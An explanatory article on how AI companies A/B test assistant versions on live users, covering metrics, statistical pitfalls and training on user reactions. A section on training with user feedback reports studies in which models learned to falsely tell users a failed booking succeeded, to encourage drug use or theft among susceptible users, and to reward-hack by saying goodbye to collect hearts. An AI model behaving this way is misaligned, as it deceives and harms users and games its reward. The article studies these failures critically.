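# A/B tests of AI assistant versions, and whether they could measure what happens to users later

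## How companies compare assistant versions on live users

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the groups, called arms. Online businesses have long chosen page layouts, search rankings and prices this way. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT now use the same method to choose between model versions. A model version is a specific trained model together with its system prompt, the instructions the company places before every conversation. Usually one arm keeps the current version (the control) while the other gets a candidate. After a week or so, the company compares how often people in each arm came back, how much they used the assistant and how they rated its answers.

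### From training to launch

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a faulty update to its GPT-4o model. The post gives an unusually full public description of how the company develops a candidate version. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and trains it further in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the final model's behavior.

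One update usually bundles many small changes to this training. Staff test the changes separately, then combine them into a candidate model. They run offline evaluations on the candidate, using fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, without live users. Experienced model designers also talk with it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated scores miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in the spring of 2025 the ones that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used measurements of invented facts and deception more to track progress.

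The candidate reaches the public only after this, in an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It then relies on human judgment to decide whether to launch, as do other companies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that experimental estimates are one input among several to such decisions.

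Most candidate versions fail at some stage of testing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, gives the numbers for one project, a model that proposes edits while a programmer types in Copilot, a programming assistant. By the later stages of the project, the team was saving a copy of the model every 100 training steps and trying each copy on 19 hand-picked cases. Copies that passed went on to four larger offline benchmarks, then to staff use and human evaluation, then to live users. In the first phase, the team did 15 fine-tuning runs and 173 reinforcement learning runs, and put 14 candidates into A/B tests before it had one it would ship. In the second phase, it did another 35 reinforcement learning runs and tested ten more candidates on live users.

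The team accepted a candidate only if it achieved its intended improvement without a statistically significant worsening in any guardrail metric, a measure that the team was not trying to improve but did not want to get worse. Even then, the team held back a launch if the results were too uncertain to rule out harm or if staff found faults. Such faults, including duplicated code and lines inserted in the wrong place, accounted for most rejections in the first phase. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs Copilot, also rejected candidates for an earlier edit model. It tested nearly thirty in the summer of 2025, but none was strong enough to replace the version it had released in May.

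### What random assignment establishes

Assigning users to versions at random helps a company tell whether a new version caused a change in behavior. If a company gave the new version to everybody on a Monday and return visits rose that week, the cause might be the version, the start of the school term or an outage at a competitor. If users chose their version, enthusiasts would pick the new one, and they come back more often anyway. In a randomized test, the arms run over the same days and chance alone decides who is in which. With enough users, the arms resemble each other in age, habits, needs and everything else, including traits nobody has measured, so the only systematic difference between them is the version. The Copilot team also checks that each arm received its intended share of users, because a shortfall would suggest that something had removed people from it.

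The version a company tests can include more than the model. In one experiment, the Copilot team tested its final model alone, and users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions than users in the control arm. In another, it tested the same model together with four changes to the editor software that displays the suggestions, and users dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions than the control arm. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance. Still, such a test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the arms, so a company can attribute the effect to the model only if it holds everything else fixed.

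Users help shape their conversations with an assistant, a complication that tests of page layouts do not have. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment that assigns some people to a rude chatbot. A therapist in that group soon steers the exchange back to civility, while an internet troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Their conversations differ because the two people differ, even though both were assigned the same chatbot. Randomization therefore identifies the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of having a rude conversation. This is usually fine for a launch decision, because versions are what a company can assign. But the company cannot tell from the test alone whether, for example, longer conversations make people return.

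Users also change what they ask in response to the answers they get. An offline evaluation gives both models the same prompts, but in a live test each model's earlier answers affect which prompts it gets next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show that the two methods can rank models in opposite order. Two models draft emails for 100 users each. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring a difficult request next. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine and 10 difficult requests and succeeds on 83.3% of them, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult requests and succeeds on 72.2%. A live test scored on usable drafts would therefore favor the old model,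 even though the new one is at least as good on both types of request.

An A/B test of model versions estimates the difference between version B and version A among people who already use the assistant, not the difference between having the assistant and having none. The difference is zero if both versions give the same bad advice about a debt, or if both save every user an hour a day. People who gave up on the product last year are in neither group. Gains from successive tests also don't add up to a known total. The Copilot team declined to multiply the gains of its two phases together because the controls, dates and users were different, so it has not measured how the final system compares with the one it started from.

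### Assigning users or assigning messages

A company can randomly assign a version once for each user, or again for each conversation or message. Meta assigns versions by user. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which each arm typically receives 10% of traffic and the comparison covers one week. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of AI agents that write software, instead assigned a variant at random for each new conversation, so the same person could rate several variants over the two to three weeks of a comparison. In side-by-side comparisons, one person sees two answers to the same message.

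Finer assignment is often the better design for judging a single answer. Each person supplies many observations, and comparing the same person's responses to different versions removes much of the noise from differences between people.

Assignment by message is close to useless for measuring anything that builds up over time. After a month, every regular user has received roughly half of their answers from each version. If some of these people have since found work, or have stopped checking what the assistant tells them, the company has no separate groups of version-A and version-B users to compare. Trust or annoyance caused by one version also affects how people treat the other. Under assignment by user, each person stays with one version, so its influence accumulates and the company can compare the groups at any later date, provided it has kept them separate and recorded who was in each.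 Some online platforms do this with a holdout, a group that stays on an older version for months. The design of an ordinary one-week test would also allow a later comparison, but the company releases the winning version to everybody when the test ends.

### Why a tiny difference shows up

Take a test with a million users in each arm. On a given day 40.0% of the control arm return to the assistant, and 40.4% of the test arm. The difference is 0.4 percentage points. Companies more often quote the lift, which Nie and colleagues define as

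lift (%) = 100 × (test mean ÷ control mean − 1),

and which here comes to 1%.

Could chance have produced the gap? Even if both arms had the same version, their return rates would differ a little, because different people happened to land in each. The standard error gives the typical size of such accidental gaps. For two return rates p₁ and p₂ in arms of n users each, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

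With these numbers, the result is about 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points. The observed gap is nearly six times that. Two identical versions would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred million tests. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.26 to 0.54 percentage points.

The gap in the example is detectable only because the arms are so large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so with 10,000 people per arm it would be about 0.7 points, too large to distinguish the same gap from noise. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a small real test of an assistant that can pass users on to human staff. With 1,328 users in one arm and 1,346 in the other, the rate at which users solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, more than twelve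 times the gap in the example, but the confidence interval still ran from −2 to +12. Only large changes were clear in that test, such as a fall from 9.56% to 2.49% in the share of responses that offered to connect the user to a person.

So a company with a million users per arm can be almost certain that the 0.4-point increase is real. It knows that about 4,000 more people came back that day than would have under the old version, but not why. Yesterday's answer may have worked, it may have failed and left them to try again, or the new version may be more pleasant to talk to. The calculation uses only counts of returns, so it gives the same standard error in each case. With a very large sample, a company can detect trivial and even harmful changes as easily as good ones.

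Testing more metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. The Copilot report lists twelve metrics per experiment and uses the common significance threshold of 0.05, which means a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm on each. If the metrics were independent, a comparison of two identical versions would show at least one "significant" difference nearly half the time. The 10.06% fall in dismissals is significant at the 0.05 threshold, but not after a correction for testing twelve metrics.

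### How much of this goes on

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. The public figures they collect include about 100,000 a year at Microsoft, "hundreds of thousands" at Meta, and more than 10,000 at Google, though the Google figure is from 2017, before the company had an assistant built on a large language model. These totals cover every kind of product change, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the experiments concern assistants. Experiments typically last from three days to three months, and a survey of 13 organizations found that most last two weeks or less.

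On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and switches features on for chosen groups of users. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the price as $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a customer, and *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) describes the platform as central to how OpenAI ships products. Raji, Statsig's founder, was to head product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and Statsig was to keep serving its other customers. In a testimonial that Statsig publishes, OpenAI's Paul Ellwood mentions "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users" but does not distinguish tests of models from tests of buttons and menus.

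Microsoft has disclosed the most about live tests of coding models. Besides the Copilot report, GitHub's *The road to better completions* states that the company ships a new completion model only when statistically significant improvements hold up in developers' real work. Since June 2026, individual customers who let Copilot pick the model may get one that is still under evaluation unless they switch this off, according to GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* adds that users can see which model produced each response. Any experiment on these customers would therefore include only people who had left the setting on, and some of them would know which version they had.

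*Behind the model launch* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, describes giving a small group of customers early access to a new model, with no control arm. They try it on their own work a few days before release, and their verdicts influence what ships. In April 2026 Anthropic also explained a run of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. Several changes had reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Engineers who began investigating in early March could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor offline evaluations reproduced the problems. One of the changes was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 and removed on April 20 because it had hurt code quality.

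According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's remedies include broader evaluations for every system prompt change, gradual rollouts, and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change reaches. It also works as an experiment if the company randomly chooses who gets the change first and compares them with those who don't have it yet.

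## What the tests score

Companies score a live test using two kinds of records, activity logs and user reactions. Activity logs cover every user in the test and record which days they used the assistant, how many messages they sent and how soon they replied to an answer. Reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, cover only the users who give them.

### Breadth and depth of use

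Meta has published formulas for the two metrics by which it judges its AI characters. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the product. For each user i in an arm, Nie and colleagues note whether that user was active in each period of the test, such as each day of the week, and compute

Ȳᵢ = periods in which user i was active ÷ periods in the test

breadth = (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳₙ) ÷ n,

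where n is the number of users in the arm. Engagement depth measures how much people use the product, given that they use it at all. Let Sᵢ be user i's total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and let Aᵢ be 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Then

depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ).

In a hypothetical arm of three people, one is active on all seven days and sends 60 messages, another is active on two days and sends 4, and the third is never active. Breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0) ÷ 3, or 43%. Depth is 64 ÷ 2, or 32 messages. The inactive user lowers breadth but doesn't affect depth.

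A one-word greeting and a four-hour conversation count equally toward breadth, because either makes the day active. Depth distinguishes between them, but it is noisier because a few very heavy users can move the average. When Meta tested the ninth version of its model, the 95% confidence interval for the lift was about +0.7% to +2.8% for breadth and −3.0% to +6.0% for depth.

Depth also has a flaw that a larger sample does not fix. It averages over active users only, and a new version can change who is active. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people. In the control arm, 400 regulars use the assistant every day and send 50 messages each, 400 light users use it on one day and send 5 each, and 200 don't use it. The new version annoys half of the light users so much that they don't use it at all, but it doesn't change how the regulars use it.

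| | Control | Test | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars (50 messages each) | 400 | 400 | |
| Light users (5 messages each) | 400 | 200 | |
| Inactive | 200 | 400 | |
| Total messages | 22,000 | 21,000 | −4.5% |
| Depth | 27.5 | 35.0 | +27.3% |
| Breadth | 45.7% | 42.9% | −6.3% |

Depth rises by 27% although nobody sent any extra messages. The same flaw can make a better version score worse. If a version brought back 100 of the control arm's 200 inactive people and each sent 5 messages, total messages would rise but depth would fall from 27.5 to 25.

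Random assignment makes the two arms alike as wholes, but it doesn't make their active users alike, because whether people are active after assignment depends partly on the version they were given. Averaging over everyone in each arm avoids this problem. That average equals depth multiplied by the share of people who were active, so in the example it falls from 22 messages per person (27.5 × 0.8) to 21 (35 × 0.6).

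Meta reports breadth alongside depth, which helps check whether depth rose only because light users left. That is unlikely for its thirteenth version, which raised depth by 19.4% and breadth by 2.1% in the same test. But Nie and colleagues publish only percentage changes, so an outsider can't tell whether a typical active user sent five messages a week or fifty, or what share of users was active at all.

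### Time, replies and successful sessions

Some companies count time instead of messages. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, two people say Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting at xAI. It measures how long people spend conversing with Grok, the company's chatbot. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, and the investigation does not establish whether xAI scores A/B tests this way.

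Time and message counts both treat more use as better, which is doubtful for an assistant that people consult to get something done. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. Using nine weeks of logs from 372 developers, they had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message. Conversations with a negative tone ran to about 10 turns, against 6 for positive and 4 for neutral. Part of this gap arises because a longer conversation offers more chances to show any feeling. That would explain why neutral conversations are the shortest, but it explains less well why negative ones outlast positive ones. A more natural explanation is that people keep typing when the assistant keeps getting it wrong, and a depth metric would count those extra messages in the assistant's favor.

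Meta also records whether the user sends another message within ten minutes of a response. It trains a model on these records to estimate the probability of continuation, p(continue), for responses that no user has seen. Nie and colleagues take a quick reply as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. This is a fair assumption for a character whose purpose is to chat, but it fits a request for information much less well. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages in the conversations they analyzed contained positive feedback. They attribute this to people often ending the conversation once they are satisfied.

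The continuation measure cannot distinguish a user who got a complete answer from one who gave up, since neither writes again. It also counts "Thanks, and what about the second form?" the same as "That's not what I asked." A user who tries a recipe and reports success an hour later counts as not having continued.

The tone of users' messages could help tell these cases apart. According to Fidelity's *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called time spent a crude proxy for quality and said Microsoft can now extract sentiment from anonymized logs. He has also said that the company tracks daily and weekly users and intensity of use for Copilot, its consumer assistant, but that he focuses the team on "SSR, the rate of successful sessions". What such a rate measures depends on how a successful session is defined.

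Nam and colleagues give some idea of how well a rule based on tone would work. Their classifier found a negative tone in about 7% of all user messages and a positive one in about 1%. It matched two researchers' hand labels in 75% of a sample, and did better on negative messages (85%) than on positive ones (69%). Even a perfect classifier would measure only what the user thinks of the answer. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

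Developers whose messages were more positive over four weeks were also only slightly more likely to use the assistant in the following four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone statistically accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. People keep using a tool at work for many reasons besides liking it, so a count of returns is a poor guide to how they felt about the answers.

Makers of coding tools can also check what happens to the output. The code editor Cursor, for instance, tracks whether its agent's edits stay in the user's code. When an assistant explains a lease or suggests how to approach a brother after a quarrel, the logs contain no comparable record.

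### Thumbs and other reactions

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. Meta's characters appear in messaging apps, where users can react to a message with an emoji, and Meta has experimented with "love" reactions, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. Nie and colleagues interpret a love reaction as strong approval of a response that moved the user, a thumbs-up as a sign that the response was helpful or accurate, and a written comment as a sign that it needs improvement. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down fairly reliable evidence that something went wrong, but warns that user feedback sometimes favors the more agreeable answer.

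These clicks can be turned into a score in more than one way. Suppose version A gets 450 thumbs-up and 150 thumbs-down, and version B gets 400 and 100, each on 100,000 answers. B has more thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs (80% against 75%), but A has more as a share of all answers (0.45% against 0.40%). OpenAI lists thumbs among the measures it looks at in A/B tests but does not say which calculation it uses.

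The small numbers in this example are realistic. The Google developers rated about 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of their conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. At that rate, a company with hundreds of millions of users still collects many ratings, but only from the minority of users who give them.

Little public evidence exists on who submits this feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that the number and characteristics of the people who submit feedback to ChatGPT are not publicly available. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents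 who had never used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing they existed. The survey is old, and its sample was not representative. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, and more than three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

If daily users do most of the rating, a version that pleases them but confuses occasional users could still get more thumbs-up. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of potential raters, but it doesn't make those raters representative of all users. When a company scores thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs, it has the same problem as with depth, because a version can change who clicks as well as what they click.

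When Meta trained models to predict its users' reactions, it found other distortions, including one that affects clarifying questions. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks for more detail and give it to the concrete answer that follows. Models trained on these clicks came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the later answer right. In an A/B test, the effect depends on how the score is calculated. If the score is thumbs-up per user, a click counts for the version no matter which message receives it. If it is thumbs-up per response, a version that asks one question before every answer produces twice as many responses for the same number of clicks, so its score halves.

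Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of conversations, when they are saying thank you and good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up then learns to give pleasantries high scores, even though they just happened to be nearby when the user clicked. Nie and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or good advice.

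The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies with the type of conversation. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, have quite different ratios, so a model that predicts reactions can score well by recognizing the type without judging the quality of the response. Outside social chat, ratings similarly vary with the type of request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, found that messages asking for information or advice get better ratings than other requests, both from users and from a classifier that estimates satisfaction.

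This matters for A/B tests because a new version can change what people ask for, as in Li's example of the email drafts. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of images and 0.5% of role-play responses. If images make up 20% of the traffic and role-play the rest, the overall rate is 0.8%. A version that encourages people to request more images, raising their share to 40%, would lift the overall rate to 1.1%, an increase of nearly 38%, even if neither the images nor the role-play got better. Comparing the arms within each type of request would show that the rate for each type hadn't changed, although the people making each type of request might differ between the arms.

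Meta's prediction models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the response they were supposed to score, so a mediocre reply in a conversation that had been going well got a high score. Users may well do the same when they click, in which case a thumbs-up would partly reflect the whole conversation. That would matter little when comparing two versions over a week, but it would make the click a poor label for any one response.

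### Choosing between two answers

Side-by-side comparison removes some of these problems. Because the same person judges both answers to one message, neither version can score higher just because it received easier requests or more generous raters. The usual score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the new version wins. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

Before releasing its characters to the public, Meta had annotators compare two models while chatting. At each turn, they saw a response from each model and picked the more engaging one. Meta then continued the conversation with one of the two responses chosen at random, regardless of the annotator's preference, so that the history would not favor either model. OpenAI asks ordinary ChatGPT users for comparisons. In 2023, as Cooper and Zafiroglu describe, users who regenerated an answer could rate the new one as better,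 worse or the same, and by May 2024 the interface sometimes displayed two answers for the user to choose between.

Individual choices are noisy. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses and checked how well a model could predict their verdicts. Before training on this data, the model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 59% of pairs, and with the shared verdict on 67% of the pairs where all three agreed. Training raised the second figure to about 71% and barely changed the first. Unanimous pairs are probably easier to predict, which explains some of the difference. But the result suggests that one person's choice depends so much on chance and personal taste that it may not reflect a real improvement. Averaging over thousands of choices removes much of this noise, but it doesn't show how much better the winner was, because a slight preference and a strong one each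 count as one win.

Users' choices can also depend on how an answer looks. When Meta builds training data from such pairs, it filters them by differences in length and number of emojis so that the model does not learn to treat these as signs of quality. A company that scores an A/B test by users' choices would need a similar safeguard.

The most important limit is that users choose before acting on either answer. Someone comparing two explanations of a lab result can tell which is clearer or kinder, but not which is right unless they already know some medicine. If they follow the advice and it turns out badly, the recorded choice doesn't change. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually have the same weakness. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, even if they had since learned something new.

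### Stated aims and disclosed metrics

Meta's stated aim for its characters is the same as its metric. Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement. Companies that sell general assistants describe their aims differently.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that an agent may finish a task while the user is not in the app. But OpenAI also tracks whether users come back each day, week or month, and treats their return as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful.

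The return rates are the only measure of success OpenAI discloses in the post. OpenAI names no measure of whether people did what they came to do. It says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment, but does not describe the new measurements.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement." According to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees told the newspaper that in October 2025 Turley linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing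 daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company-wide growth target gives staff a reason to favor versions that bring people back, even though it isn't itself the criterion for an A/B test.

OpenAI's reasoning about returns is partly persuasive. People tend to abandon tools that waste their time, and a subscriber who stays for a year has presumably found some use for the product. But whether people return also depends on whether they still need help. A tenant who used the assistant to write a letter about a dispute has reason to ask about it again only if the letter failed. People also return out of habit or loneliness. A one-week test can measure daily returns, but to learn whether a version affects monthly returns, a company has to keep the test groups separate for more than a month.

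Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why its assistant has no ads, argues that ads would create an incentive to optimize for how long people spend using it and how often they return. It says these metrics "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", and that the most useful conversation might be a short one.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, says that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, such as having Claude write code they don't want to learn to write themselves. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds real value to their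 lives, not because they feel compelled to.

This standard depends on why somebody returns. An activity log records only that they did, so Anthropic would need other evidence to know whether a new version meets the standard, such as people's later answers about whether they were glad to have relied on Claude. Neither document names a metric that Anthropic uses to compare versions on live users.

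## How test results shape the next model

A company can use the results of a live test to change its assistant in two ways. It can train several candidate models, compare them on users and launch the one that scores best, without using the results to change any of the models. Or it can train a model on users' reactions, so that each thumbs-up or undone edit slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses.

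The decision to launch or drop a candidate is a single yes or no, however many users took part in the test. Training can use millions of labeled responses, each linking a reaction to specific words, but it has trouble using results that can't be traced to a particular response. If a user returns next week, any of the thirty answers they got this week might be the reason, or none of them. So companies usually train a reward model to predict a score for a single response, such as the chance of a thumbs-up, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

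### Early experiments with user signals

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used reactions from its users without retraining the chatbot. They trained small reward models on the app's conversations. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app displayed the one a reward model scored highest.

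The team compared three reward models, each predicting a different reaction, with a control arm that had no reward model. New users stayed in their arm for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

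The uncertainty on each retention figure is about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a company that judged this test by conversation length would have picked the worst of the three commercially. The retention gains also kept growing over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have understated them.

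Chai's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". To address this, it proposes measuring the average time spent per visiting user, which is another measure of use.

Choosing among four drafts is a weak form of optimization, because the chatbot can only give responses it would have drafted anyway. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when users' reactions change the model itself. The researchers put Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, through repeated rounds of conversation, feedback and retraining. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

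Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded the model for supporting this. The researchers then made only 2% of these users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

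The obvious precautions helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little in the therapy-like setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking at all. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

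This last result is the most relevant to A/B tests, which also use averages. In an arm of a million people, 2% is 20,000 people. If the new version harms them but they like using it, their thumbs-up raise its score, while a guardrail metric averaged over the whole arm hardly changes. But the experiment included no real users, and its susceptible users were easier to identify than real ones might be. Williams and colleagues showed that this kind of training can produce such a strategy, but not how often it would do so with real users.

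### Training on love reactions

Meta tried the same approach with real users of its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a response, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who like the assistant are more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so a version that earns more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back.

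The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on safety. The team then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts in each arm.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
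| Hearts per million responses (approx.) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is too large to be due to chance, but the 9.7% rise is less certain than it looks. Its p-value of 0.034 comes from a calculation that treats every prompt as independent, even though the team assigned versions by user and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. Correcting for this would widen the confidence interval, which already comes close to zero.

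The "bye" row shows reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the training therefore rewarded farewells. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a goodbye. The version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline.

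Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

If Meta had scored this test by hearts alone, the version with the lowest helpfulness score would have won. The goodbyes might have lowered a count of messages per user, since a model that keeps ending conversations gives people fewer chances to write. Scoring by several metrics can therefore expose some tricks, but neither hearts nor message counts would measure whether the relationship advice was any good.

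The same reward model can also help choose among candidates. Han and colleagues used it to score how ten earlier versions, none trained on hearts, responded to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate in Meta's live tests of those versions. The researchers suggest using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block candidates that would lower the heart rate, before any user tries them. They warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict this way.

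### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, the code editor mentioned above, trains on its users' reactions several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

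0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this reward learns to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to deal with. Here training on user signals reduced the amount of output, because the reward put a price on interruptions.

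Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, though most of Composer's training comes from other methods. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training of a base model, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic coding problems. These problems can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. The live loop adds real programmers to the training.

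*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs offline evaluations to catch serious regressions and releases the result. Speed matters because training works best on data from the model being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

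In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor published neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

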